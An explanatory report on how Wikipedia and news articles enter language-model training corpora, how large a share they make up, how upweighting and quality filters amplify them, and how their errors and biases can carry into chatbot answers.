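# Wikipedia and news as training data for language models, and the errors and biases they pass on

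## How does a text in the training data come to affect what a model says?

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by making such predictions repeatedly, each based on the text so far. The program learns from a corpus, a collection of text that for the largest models runs to trillions of words, many of them from the public web. Wikipedia and news articles make up only a small part of it, but developers have long treated them as some of the best text they can get. Both sources contain errors and describe some people, places and opinions more fully or more favourably than others. Researchers have tried in several ways to find out how far these faults carry over into chatbots' answers, and readers need some idea of how training works and how people write the two sources to understand the results.

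### From a sentence to a probability

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, a comparison of Wikipedia with the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, quote the opening of a Wikipedia article on a coal-fired plant in West Bengal: "Mejia Thermal Power Station is located at Durlabhpur". A model in training reads such a sentence as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. After each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that after "is located at" it gives "Durlabhpur" a probability of one in ten thousand (and suppose, to keep things simple, that the name is a single token). The training procedure turns this into a score, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

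loss = −ln p(next token | preceding tokens)

In the example the loss is about 9.2. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. If the probability has risen to one in a thousand after the model has been trained on the sentence several times, the loss is down to 6.9. The procedure never checks where the power station is, so a false sentence goes through the same steps as a true one.

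A model that has learned the claim, and not only those exact words, should also answer "Durlabhpur" to a question worded quite differently. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that measured both kinds of learning. The researchers took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data, and resumed training with short passages added about invented things, such as a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. In one version, the same passage appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps. After each exposure, the researchers measured the probability of a key phrase in a sentence from the passage, in a paraphrase of that sentence, and in a sentence that combined several of the passage's statements. All three probabilities rose immediately, the original wording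 most and the combination least, and then lost part of the gain before the next exposure. In their account, a model learns a fact by accumulating these small gains faster than it loses them, which would explain why models do badly on facts that few documents mention.

When the passage was reworded each time it was repeated, the gap between the original sentence and its paraphrase almost disappeared. Identical copies gave a bigger immediate gain, but it faded faster, and the two methods had reached a similar level by the end of the run.

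O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found something similar when they taught invented facts to finished models from the Qwen3 family. One such fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They marked answers strictly, by whether the model answered the question, and leniently, by whether it at least stated the relevant fact. After training on one statement of each fact in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models could often recite a fact that they could not apply. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. The models were small and had already been trained, so the exact figures probably do not transfer to a large model's first training. But if the pattern holds there, a model should be better able to use a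 claim that many writers have put in their own words than one that a hundred newspapers have reprinted verbatim.

### What each stage of training can change

Developers train current models in stages, and a Wikipedia article can turn up in any of them. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the process for six open models. The largest began with pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Pretraining is plain next-token prediction, and the team credits it with giving the model most of its knowledge.

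Mid-training came next, with the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including more long documents, reasoning and code. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training; here it means the late, shorter part of pretraining. Because the corpus is smaller, a source that developers select for this stage can make up a much larger share of it than it did earlier in pretraining.

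Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, it consisted mainly of reinforcement learning followed by further training on demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the results, and training favours whatever succeeded. One of the skills trained was abstention, or declining to answer. Post-training can therefore hide or soften a claim that the model picked up earlier, or change its tone. It can also add facts, as it did in the experiments with Zorvathine. This makes the effect of the corpus harder to identify. A political lean in a finished chatbot, for example, may come from pretraining text or from the preferences that people expressed in post-training, so some researchers prefer to test the base model, the version that exists before post-training.

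A model may still store something about a fact when it answers questions about it wrongly or not at all. O'Neill and colleagues taught their models twenty facts one after another, then tested them on the early ones. With the repeated-statement method, models failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the median case, the statement's probability still kept 69% of its original increase.

### Stored text and retrieved text

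According to Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, data can shape a model's behaviour as training data or as input context. The second route is retrieval, in which the system searches for documents when it answers and adds their text to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. If a volunteer corrects a Wikipedia article this morning, a chatbot that looks it up this afternoon can use the correction, while one that relies on its weights will go on using the old version until its developer trains it again.

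Retrieved text can also strongly affect a model's answers. In the study by O'Neill and colleagues, the original Qwen3 model answered 4% of the questions about invented facts correctly by lenient marking, and 91% when the prompt included the fact.

It is hard to tell from a model's output whether a text came from its weights or its prompt. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's entry on the Mejia plant repeats Wikipedia's text, including a grammatical error ("Commissioned on 1996"). A model could in principle reproduce that from its weights. It seems more likely that the software had the Wikipedia article in its prompt, because 56% of Grokipedia's entries at launch carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, though this entry did not.

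A model also may not judge retrieved documents as a careful person would. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models false claims about invented people, along with news reports supporting the claims. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims when it saw one report and 71% when it saw three identical reports under the names of different outlets. The rate for phi4 rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the four, accepted 64% with one report and did not accept significantly more with three copies. It accepted none when a note explained that the copies were reprints of one story. All four models are now old, and the newest ones may do better.

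### How people make Wikipedia and the news

Hundreds of thousands of volunteers write Wikipedia each month, in more than 300 language editions. These figures come from *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) by Johnson, Liou and colleagues, most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site. The Foundation leaves the articles to the volunteers and steps in only rarely, for legal or safety reasons.

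Under the verifiability policy that Wikipedia's volunteers wrote, editors may not add a claim, even if they are certain it is true, unless a reliable source has already published it. Academic work, books from respected publishers and reputable newspapers qualify. Personal blogs and social media posts mostly do not, and neither does Wikipedia itself. If no reliable, independent source covers a subject, Wikipedia should have no article on it.

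Another rule, neutral point of view, governs how editors use their sources. Editors following it represent published views fairly and in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. They do not aim for a midpoint between opponents, so an article whose sources are mostly critical will read as mostly critical. Johnson and colleagues divide the rule into tone, which means avoiding loaded language, and due weight, which means how much space each view receives. They consider due weight much harder to assess. A biased source can still be reliable. A government's press office, for example, is good evidence of the government's position. Johnson and colleagues count only 126 language editions with a written version of the rule, and editions differ in how they interpret it and in how many editors and sources they can draw on.

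In news, a reporter interviews people or reads documents, an editor checks and reworks the story, and the outlet publishes it within hours or days. Reuters' *Standards & Values* commits its journalists to accuracy, freedom from bias and correcting errors openly. But a news story describes a situation at one moment, and publishers rarely update old stories to reflect later changes.

Much of the news also exists in many copies. Agencies such as the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters sell their stories to other outlets, and *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how American agency staff, regional bureaus and local papers could each edit or shorten a story. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues detected a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9%. Of 150 matching pairs they checked, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from papers with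 the same owner, and 27 were false matches, mostly pages that shared some standard text. Even allowing for the false matches, 18.9% is probably too low, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection, so the partners of many copies were missing, and their detector could not detect rewritten stories. Rewriting seems to be common, at least at agencies. *Rewrite the News* (2026) traced how the Slovenian Press Agency reused text from foreign agencies and found that only 4.4% of cases were sentences that matched one to one. The rest merged or split the original sentences.

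Copying makes corrections less effective. Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute, describes an AP story from July 2017 which reported that a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, had been beaten to death, when he had survived. AP corrected the story six days later, but client outlets paste agency stories into their own sites, and sometimes only the agency's version is corrected. A corpus collected from the web afterwards could easily contain the error many times and the correction once.

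Wikipedia also depends on the news. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, classified 336,686 citations in 1,000 of English Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles and found that 43.5% were to news reporting. In the average article on culture, a category that includes biographies and sport, the share was 55%. Heavily revised articles are not typical, and *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022) cites an estimate that news makes up almost 20% of external references across English Wikipedia. Journalists also sometimes take facts from Wikipedia, so a claim that a model learned from the encyclopedia and a dozen newspapers may come from a single report.

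### Four faults that can pass into a model

The AP story about Volovodyuk contained a statement that was already false when it was published. Other statements in the training data were true when published but are now outdated. An article that names last year's prime minister is accurate as a record, but a model has no sure way to detect that a newer article has superseded it, and the older texts may well outnumber the newer ones.

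Wording can slant how a text presents something, even if every fact in it is correct. An obvious case is praise stated as fact. Johnson and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, a fact presented as opinion: "Scientists believe that the Earth is round."

Coverage can be unequal within an article, where one side's arguments may get five paragraphs and the other's a sentence, or across a whole encyclopedia or newspaper archive, where some countries, languages and kinds of people get far more text than others. This can happen even when everyone follows the rules, because Wikipedia's editors write only about what reliable sources have covered, and gaps in those sources become gaps in Wikipedia. A model trained on this text will probably lack information about poorly covered subjects, or base its answers about them on a better-documented case. Slant and unequal coverage are also harder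 to measure than falsehood, because a researcher must first decide what a fair text would look like.

### Four kinds of evidence

A corpus study examines the training text itself, and often compares it with what a model can recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took 1,197 facts in twelve languages and counted the documents in OLMo's corpus that mention both halves of each fact, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of the count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. The count was less reliable for predicting whether the model knew a particular fact. When every fact above a cut-off was classed as known and every fact below it as unknown, the best cut-off found was right 84% of the time in Greek and only 60% in Spanish, partly because some facts transfer from English. Such a study can also show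 only correlation. Facts that appear often may be easier to learn for other reasons, and *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns or forgets.

Showing that a text affects what a model says takes a controlled training experiment, in which researchers change the training data and observe the result. Chang and colleagues added passages to the data. Kandpal and colleagues, whose work the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) summarises, removed the documents relevant to certain questions before training and found that the model then did worse on those questions. No other available evidence is as convincing. But these experiments are expensive, so researchers mostly run them on small models or for short stretches of training, often with invented facts. They show how a text can affect a model, but not whether a particular newspaper affected a particular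 commercial chatbot.

Data attribution starts with an output and estimates which training documents contributed most to it. Some methods search the corpus for similar text. Others, such as influence functions, estimate how the output would change if a document had been given slightly more or less weight in training. Wührl and colleagues call the problem "still largely unsolved", and attribution requires access to training data that commercial developers do not disclose. Copied text makes attribution harder, since a search may find the Wikipedia article when the model mostly learned the sentence from other sites that had copied it.

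The remaining method, the output audit, needs no access to the training data. Researchers put many questions to a finished model and score the answers. This is the only one of the four methods that outsiders can apply to any chatbot on the market, and it measures what users get. It cannot show where an answer came from, and even a citation does not help much. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked chatbots questions about the news and told them to cite their sources. They did so in 86% of responses for Hindi and around 94% for the US and Canada, but how often a chatbot cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. An auditor can narrow down the possible origins of an answer by switching off search, where the product allows it, or by putting the same questions to the base model, where the developer has released one.

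## How much of the training data is Wikipedia and news?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how much of their training text comes from Wikipedia or from news. European law now requires them to describe their training data publicly, but their descriptions so far are too general for anyone to work out the share. Some other developers publish their training corpus or a breakdown of it, and Wikipedia makes up well under 1% of the text in those corpora. News seems to make up a tenth or more of ordinary web text, spread across many outlets.

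### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, using a set template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must name the large public datasets it used and its crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The list would probably show whether a developer had scraped Wikipedia or the BBC, but not how many tokens each supplied.

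OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) lists the amount of training text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range on the form. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the space for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, including patent repositories, legal resources and "community and general-interest sites". The summary also mentions "reference materials" elsewhere.

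Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July 2026, is similar. It also reports more than 10 trillion text tokens and names Common Crawl, along with unspecified datasets from the sharing platforms GitHub and Hugging Face. The crawled text includes "predominantly text-based reference sites". Neither company names Wikipedia or any news outlet, and neither document contains the word "news".

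Both companies probably included Wikipedia and news. Common Crawl contains pages from Wikipedia and thousands of news sites, and an encyclopedia would naturally fall under the heading "reference". But the two summaries don't support the common claim that Wikipedia and news are primary sources for these models, if "primary" means supplying much of the text.

Other large developers are no more specific. Google (2026) describes the sites crawled for Gemini 3 Pro as educational, government, legal and research sites. The French company Mistral (2026) refers to "general-knowledge domain names" and does not name its crawler. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names one website, the company's own social network X, but no encyclopedia or newspaper.

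The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has been collecting and grading these documents. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reports that no provider had indicated which specific websites it crawled. Most providers that named Common Crawl did not give the version. Common Crawl releases new snapshots periodically, so without the version an outsider cannot look up which pages a developer started from.

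The Lab grades each summary using 242 measures and gives it one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method in full. GPT-6 Astra's summary received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's received C and D+. The grades apply to the summaries rather than the training data, so a developer could get an A for describing a poor corpus perfectly.

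Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five summaries by 12 January 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, noted that OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpacexAI) had not produced any. The Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries. It also includes 46 models that the Lab thinks should have a summary but for which it could find none. The newer entries include Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which received the same two grades as the one for Opus 5, and one for Claude Opus 5.5, which the Lab has not graded yet.

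Developers may publish fuller lists now that the EU's AI Office can enforce the rule, as it has been able to since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

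### One developer that names both

The chipmaker NVIDIA also develops a family of models called Nemotron. Its summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, dated 10 August 2026, lists more than twenty public datasets. They include Wikimedia's dumps, which are the complete copies of Wikipedia and its sister projects that the Wikimedia Foundation offers for download, and CC-NEWS, a collection of news articles that Common Crawl keeps apart from its general archive. NVIDIA also lists two crawled domains, github.com and youtube.com. Three days earlier, the Lab had found no crawled domains listed anywhere, but these two are very unlikely to be the full top 10%.

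NVIDIA (2026) also published token counts for one of these models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The datasets in its main table add up to about 12 trillion tokens. English web text derived from Common Crawl makes up 9.1 trillion, or roughly three quarters, and computer code another 2.1 trillion. Wikimedia and CC-NEWS appear only in a separate list, without counts, so even for this model we know that it was trained on both sources but not how much text came from either.

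NVIDIA's lists also show why a single figure for Wikipedia's share would be hard to define. The Lightning model's training data included SQuAD and HotpotQA, two question-and-answer sets that researchers built from Wikipedia passages. The dataset list for an earlier NVIDIA model, which handles images as well as text, has twenty entries of material that NVIDIA derived from Wikimedia's page files for reading text in images. A count of tokens from wikipedia.org would miss all of this material, although it is in some sense Wikipedia's content.

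Synthetic text, which is written by another AI model, causes a bigger difficulty. NVIDIA states that a substantial proportion of the Nemotron corpus is synthetic or "synthetically rephrased", meaning that a model rewrote an existing document. A rephrased news article still contains the reporter's facts, and perhaps the reporter's mistakes, but it no longer has a web address. OpenAI and Anthropic also used synthetic text but do not say how much.

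### Wikipedia's share

The size of Wikipedia is public, so a rough upper estimate is possible even for closed models. A cleaned copy of the English edition comes to about 4.3 billion tokens. If a model trains on 10 trillion tokens and sees that copy once, the share is

4.3 billion ÷ 10,000 billion = 0.00043, or about 0.04%.

One copy of Wikipedia makes up one token in every 2,300, or about 0.04%, of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic both report training on more than 10 trillion tokens, so the share is lower for their models. NVIDIA trained the Lightning model on more than 20 trillion, which lowers the share to about 0.02%.

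The open model Olmo 3 provides a check on this, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training corpus, Dolma 3, and its composition. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply about 2.5 billion of the roughly 6 trillion tokens in the main pretraining mix, again 0.04%. Web pages from Common Crawl supply about 76%, and scientific PDFs about 14%.

The real share could be higher than 0.04% for several reasons. The calculation leaves out the other language editions, and Wikipedia can be a large part of the text online in languages that have little of it. Other websites copy Wikipedia's articles, and some of those copies remain after deduplication. Developers can also train a model on the same articles several times. Even so, it would take more than twenty copies of the English edition to make up 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

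Wikipedia's share has also shrunk because the encyclopedia grows slowly, while developers have added more and more web text to their corpora. C4, a filtered copy of one month of Common Crawl, was a standard training corpus around 2020 and held only about 156 billion tokens. When The Washington Post analysed it in 2023, Wikipedia was its second-largest website, with 0.19% of the tokens.

### News takes up far more room

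In the same analysis of C4, news and media sites supplied about 13% of the material that The Washington Post could sort by subject, behind only business and technology. This share is large because there are so many news sites. Five of the ten largest websites were news outlets, but the largest of these, the *New York Times*, supplied only 0.06% of the tokens, about a third of Wikipedia's share.

News makes up about 14% of AraMix, a much newer corpus of Arabic web text, which is a similar proportion. If 13% of a 10-trillion-token corpus were news, it would contain 1.3 trillion tokens of news, about 300 times the size of English Wikipedia.

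No leading developer has confirmed a figure like that, and theirs may be lower. Both percentages describe web text alone, while a current corpus also contains large amounts of code, mathematics and scientific papers. Filtering may lower the share further. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a fully open model trained on 17 trillion text tokens. Two of its main sources are a collection of web pages and a collection of PDFs, both selected for educational value. A filter that favors textbook-like writing will probably discard many match reports and crime stories.

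Duplicates affect the count too. If fifty papers run the same agency story, one corpus builder may remove the duplicates and keep a single version, while another may keep all fifty. The count also depends on what is considered news. Counting everything on news sites would include a business magazine's list of the best credit cards but miss a city council's announcement of a road closure.

Wikipedia is not a main source of training data, at least by volume. News is one of the larger kinds of web text, but most of the corpus is something else.

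### When "news" means old newspapers

Developers who want to avoid legal disputes can use corpora that contain only text anyone may legally reuse. Little modern journalism is available for these corpora because recent newspaper articles are under copyright, but libraries have scanned enormous numbers of old newspapers whose copyright has expired.

The largest collection of this kind is probably *Common Corpus* (2025), from the French start-up PleIAs. It holds about two trillion tokens, of which 199.3 billion, or roughly a tenth, come from old American newspapers. The newspaper portion is about 46 times the size of English Wikipedia. In *Releasing Common Corpus*, Willison reports that the first version contained 21 million digitised American newspapers, and wonders whether the announcement meant newspaper articles.

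American copyright generally lasts 95 years from publication for work of this age, so most of these papers appeared before 1931. A model trained only on them would identify Calvin Coolidge as a recent president. The papers also contain a great deal of confident prose about the proper place of women and the supposed inferiority of other races, much of it presented as ordinary reporting. The faults of present-day news are mostly subtler. Filtering out slurs would not reliably remove articles that take segregation for granted, because they may not contain any.

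Scanning also adds errors. Old newsprint is hard for optical character recognition software to convert into text because the type is worn, the paper is stained, and the software may read straight across the narrow columns. Most of the resulting mistakes are obvious nonsense, which a filter can detect and which probably does little harm beyond wasting training time. A misread digit is worse, because a sentence with 1839 in place of 1889 is still good English and no filter will detect the error.

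"News" in the description of an open corpus may mean old newspapers, such as the *Omaha Bee* of 1905, rather than last year's Reuters articles. These papers supply long passages of edited prose that is legal to share, so they can be useful without making up most of a corpus. Developers avoid using them as a model's only source of current affairs when they have a choice.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is a similar project, with eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. *Common Corpus* puts the Common Pile's size at one trillion tokens. At that size, a single copy of English Wikipedia would make up about 0.4% of the collection, ten times its share of a 10-trillion-token corpus. NVIDIA lists the Common Pile among the sources for Nemotron, so its text also reaches larger models.

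Open projects disagree on whether they may use Wikipedia. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, describes both collections as drawing on public-domain text and on "permissively licensed" text such as Wikipedia's (the quotation marks are the Signpost's). Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy an article, but they must credit the source and release any adapted version under the same terms, a condition known as "share-alike". The Swiss National AI Institute excludes share-alike datasets from the training data for the Apertus model, which would seem to rule out a direct copy of Wikipedia. Apertus was probably trained on some Wikipedia articles anyway, because web collections like those used to train it can include Wikipedia pages.

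### Paying for Wikipedia and paying for news

Wikipedia is free to download and its licence already allows reuse, but several AI companies pay for fast, reliable delivery of its articles in a convenient format, with updates soon after an edit. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity had become customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, its commercial service. Google had signed up in 2022.

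These agreements are poor evidence of how much Wikipedia text a model was trained on, because a company that only wanted training text could download a free copy every few months. Constant updates are more useful to a search engine or to a chatbot that looks up articles as it answers.

AI companies that pay for news are mainly buying permission to use it. In an early example, OpenAI agreed in July 2023 to license part of the Associated Press's text archive. Many more publishers have since made deals with AI companies, and the EU form includes a question about such deals. Anthropic, SpacexAI and NVIDIA all answer that they have licensing agreements covering text, but none names a licensor in its answer.

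OpenAI ticks "other" rather than "yes" or "no", explaining that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content to users, access to non-public material such as archives, or both. It adds that it does not seek partnerships solely to obtain text that is already public. A deal between a newspaper and a chatbot company may therefore put the paper's articles into the chatbot's search results without changing the training data. It may also add an archive that no crawler could reach to the training data without putting it into the search results. Press announcements do not always make clear which a publisher has agreed to.

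### Which news remains after publishers block crawlers

Publishers who do not want to supply training data can list the crawlers that may not fetch their pages in a file called robots.txt. The file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to respect it, as OpenAI says it does for GPTBot, the crawler that collects its training text.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets*, checked the million most visited websites for these restrictions. About a tenth restricted AI crawlers, as did a quarter of the top thousand. News outlets were much more likely to restrict them, and 34.2% disallowed GPTBot. Among outlets rated highly for factual reporting, 55% disallowed it.

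Blocking changes the mix of available news as well as reducing the amount, because highly rated outlets block the crawler more often than others do. For example, if 40 of every 100 news outlets have the high rating, a blocking rate of 55% among them and 34.2% overall means that only about 20% of the other 60 block the crawler. It can then read 18 highly rated outlets and 48 others, so the highly rated share of available outlets falls from 40% to 27%. The 40 is invented, but any other starting figure would show a shift in the same direction.

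The number of outlets that block crawlers doesn't measure how many tokens a corpus loses, which also depends on what developers do with text they already have. Common Crawl's archive goes back many years, and NVIDIA used English snapshots from 2013 to 2025. A newspaper that began to block crawlers in 2023 may still have ten years of articles in the archive. If a developer keeps those articles, the training data will include the paper's older reporting, but coverage of later events will have to come from sites that still allow crawlers.

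The Swiss National AI Institute chose the strictest approach. It took a list of websites that were blocking at least one common AI crawler in January 2025 and removed them from all its web data back to 2013. OpenAI says it also applies opt-out signals, including those addressed to GPTBot, to public datasets where the signals are available. It does not say whether a new opt-out removes articles that a public archive collected years earlier.

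When a news site blocks crawlers, they may still collect its agency stories from other sites that carry them. Its original investigations and local reporting are easier to lose from the training data because fewer copies exist.

One court exhibit gives some idea of how much training data a large developer has removed. Google's *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3* (2024), an internal draft used in the American government's antitrust case against the company, proposes building a special version of Gemini for the search engine, partly because this version could use text that Google had filtered out of its usual training data. According to Bloomberg's account of the exhibit, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google’s A.I. Training*, Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out.

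The headline is probably overstated. 160 billion tokens is less than 2% of what other leading developers report, so it is unlikely to be all of Google's training text. In the scanned exhibit, the sentence with the estimate begins "Just for Indies", which looks like a misreading of "Indics", the languages of India and its neighbours. If so, opt-outs had halved the web text in those languages, and the exhibit does not show the effect on English. "Publishers" here also includes anyone with a website, so the 80 billion tokens may not be mostly news.

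In the same court case, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, testified that the opt-out applied only to DeepMind's work. A newspaper could therefore withdraw its articles from Gemini's training data while Google's search division went on using them for its own AI products. Pixel Envy points out that to prevent this too, the paper would have had to stop appearing in Google Search.

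## Why can such small sources have a large effect?

One copy of English Wikipedia makes up about 0.04% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, but its influence on a model can be larger than that share. Developers can train on the same article several times or save it for late in training. Their filters may keep other web pages because they resemble Wikipedia's, and other websites and AI models copy and reword its text. Copying also increases the influence of news, but the other factors increase it less.

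### Repetition and timing

Upweighting means training on a source more often than its size would imply. An epoch is one full pass over a source. The GPT-3 figures that OpenAI published in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) are still a clear example of upweighting.

| Source | Tokens collected | Share of collected text | Share of training | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
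| WebText2 (linked web pages) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, of which about 3%, or 9 billion, came from Wikipedia. Wikipedia contained 3 billion tokens, so training went through it about three times (OpenAI's figure is 3.4 because the 3% is rounded). Training covered less than half of Common Crawl, so the average Wikipedia article came up nearly eight times as often as the average web page. OpenAI gave more weight to the sources it considered better and accepted that this would cause some overfitting, where a model learns the particular wording of its training text too closely.

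Other developers did much the same. Meta trained *LLaMA* (2023) on about two and a half passes over Wikipedia and only one over most other text. Google set the sampling weights for *GLaM* (2021) partly to stop small sources such as Wikipedia from being over-sampled, but Wikipedia still made up 6% of the training mix. That was about 32 times its share of the collection, where it supplied 3 billion of 1.6 trillion tokens.

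More recent developers tend to upweight such sources near the end of training. The Allen Institute's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the pool for mid-training. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), that text made up 7.1% of the smallest sample the developers drew from the pool (50 billion tokens) and 4.9% of the largest (300 billion tokens), which included it four times. The same text had already appeared in pretraining. For the model trained on *The Common Pile v0.1*, text from Wikimedia's sites made up 15.3% of the final 37.7 billion tokens. The openly licensed collection had so little news that it made up only 0.33% of those tokens, even though the developers used every article twice.

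NVIDIA also divides pretraining into a first phase with varied data and a second with mostly high-quality data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) both give Wikipedia as an example of high-quality data. NVIDIA switched to the second phase after 94% of training for Nano and 80% for Super. For the largest model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it switched at about 75%, which leaves roughly 5 trillion tokens for the second phase. One pass over English Wikipedia would be less than 0.1% of that, so being included in the final phase matters much less when the phase is this long.

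A source can also become more prominent without any repetition. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) trained a small English model on about a trillion tokens in three stages, using each document only once. Wikipedia made up 0.1% of the first stage, 2.2% of the second and 3.4% of the last. Its share grew because the researchers had sorted documents by length and Wikipedia has many long articles, and because the last stage was only a thirtieth the size of the first. The share of CC-News, a news collection, rose from 0.8% to 3.8% and then fell to zero. The model has 31 million parameters (weights) and turns text into numerical representations for sorting and searching. It is not a chatbot, so these figures are weak evidence of how developers mix data for one.

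Text seen late in training may have more influence because the model has less time to forget it. Chang and colleagues observed such forgetting between exposures. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports trials in which developers upweighted Arabic text, English web text and mathematics during the last 10% of training. Scores rose most in those areas. However, developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so each passage changes the weights less. Shtopko and colleagues began their last stage at a twentieth of the first stage's peak rate and then reduced the rate to zero. Wikipedia's share rose about thirtyfold between those stages, but its influence probably rose by much less.

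### Filters that look for pages like Wikipedia's

A quality filter scores web pages and discards those with low scores. To build an early one, engineers took a set of trusted texts, usually including Wikipedia, and a set of random web pages, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The simplest kind gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words on a page to get a total s, and converts the total into a probability that the page belongs with the trusted texts:

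p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose "census" has a weight of 0.8, "municipality" 0.5 and "checkout" −1.2. A page with the first two words has a total of 1.3 and a probability of 0.79. Adding "checkout" reduces the probability to 0.52. A real filter adds up thousands of weights. The sum doesn't depend on whether the page is true, so a page of invented census figures would score well.

The filters for GPT-3 and GLaM both compared pages with trusted texts in this way, though both developers let some low-scoring pages through at random. *LLaMA* instead used the pages that Wikipedia cites as references as its good examples, and discarded pages that did not resemble them. Much of what Wikipedia cites is news, so this filter probably favoured the kind of journalism that Wikipedia's editors accept as a source. Some developers add cited pages directly to the training data. The research mix in *Annotations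 Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) was 6.0% Wikipedia, 8.8% CC-News and 7.4% "Wikiref", which appears to be a collection of pages that Wikipedia links to.

In 2022, researchers ran GPT-3's quality filter on articles from high school newspapers across the United States. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated, urban areas. Its scores did not match other signs of quality, including factual accuracy and literary acclaim, which suggests that those schools did not score higher simply because their newspapers were better. The filter made a model less likely to learn from what students in poor rural districts wrote about where they live.

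Developers used these filters because they worked by the usual measures. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, applied GLaM's classifier to the web corpus C4 and trained a model on what was left. Discarding the worst-scoring 9% of the text improved question-answering scores by 2.5% on average, despite the loss of data. Discarding the best-scoring text lowered scores by 3.1%, and by 5.0% on questions drawn from Wikipedia. But models trained on text that passed the filter produced more toxic language.

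Many current filters select for educational value instead. FineWeb-Edu, which supplied 79% of the first-stage data for Shtopko and colleagues, is web text selected by a classifier trained on ratings of how educational pages are. An encyclopedia article would presumably rate well, but these filters no longer use Wikipedia as their standard, and the school-newspaper result may not apply to them. The choice of examples used to train a filter still matters, and *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) tests different sets of them.

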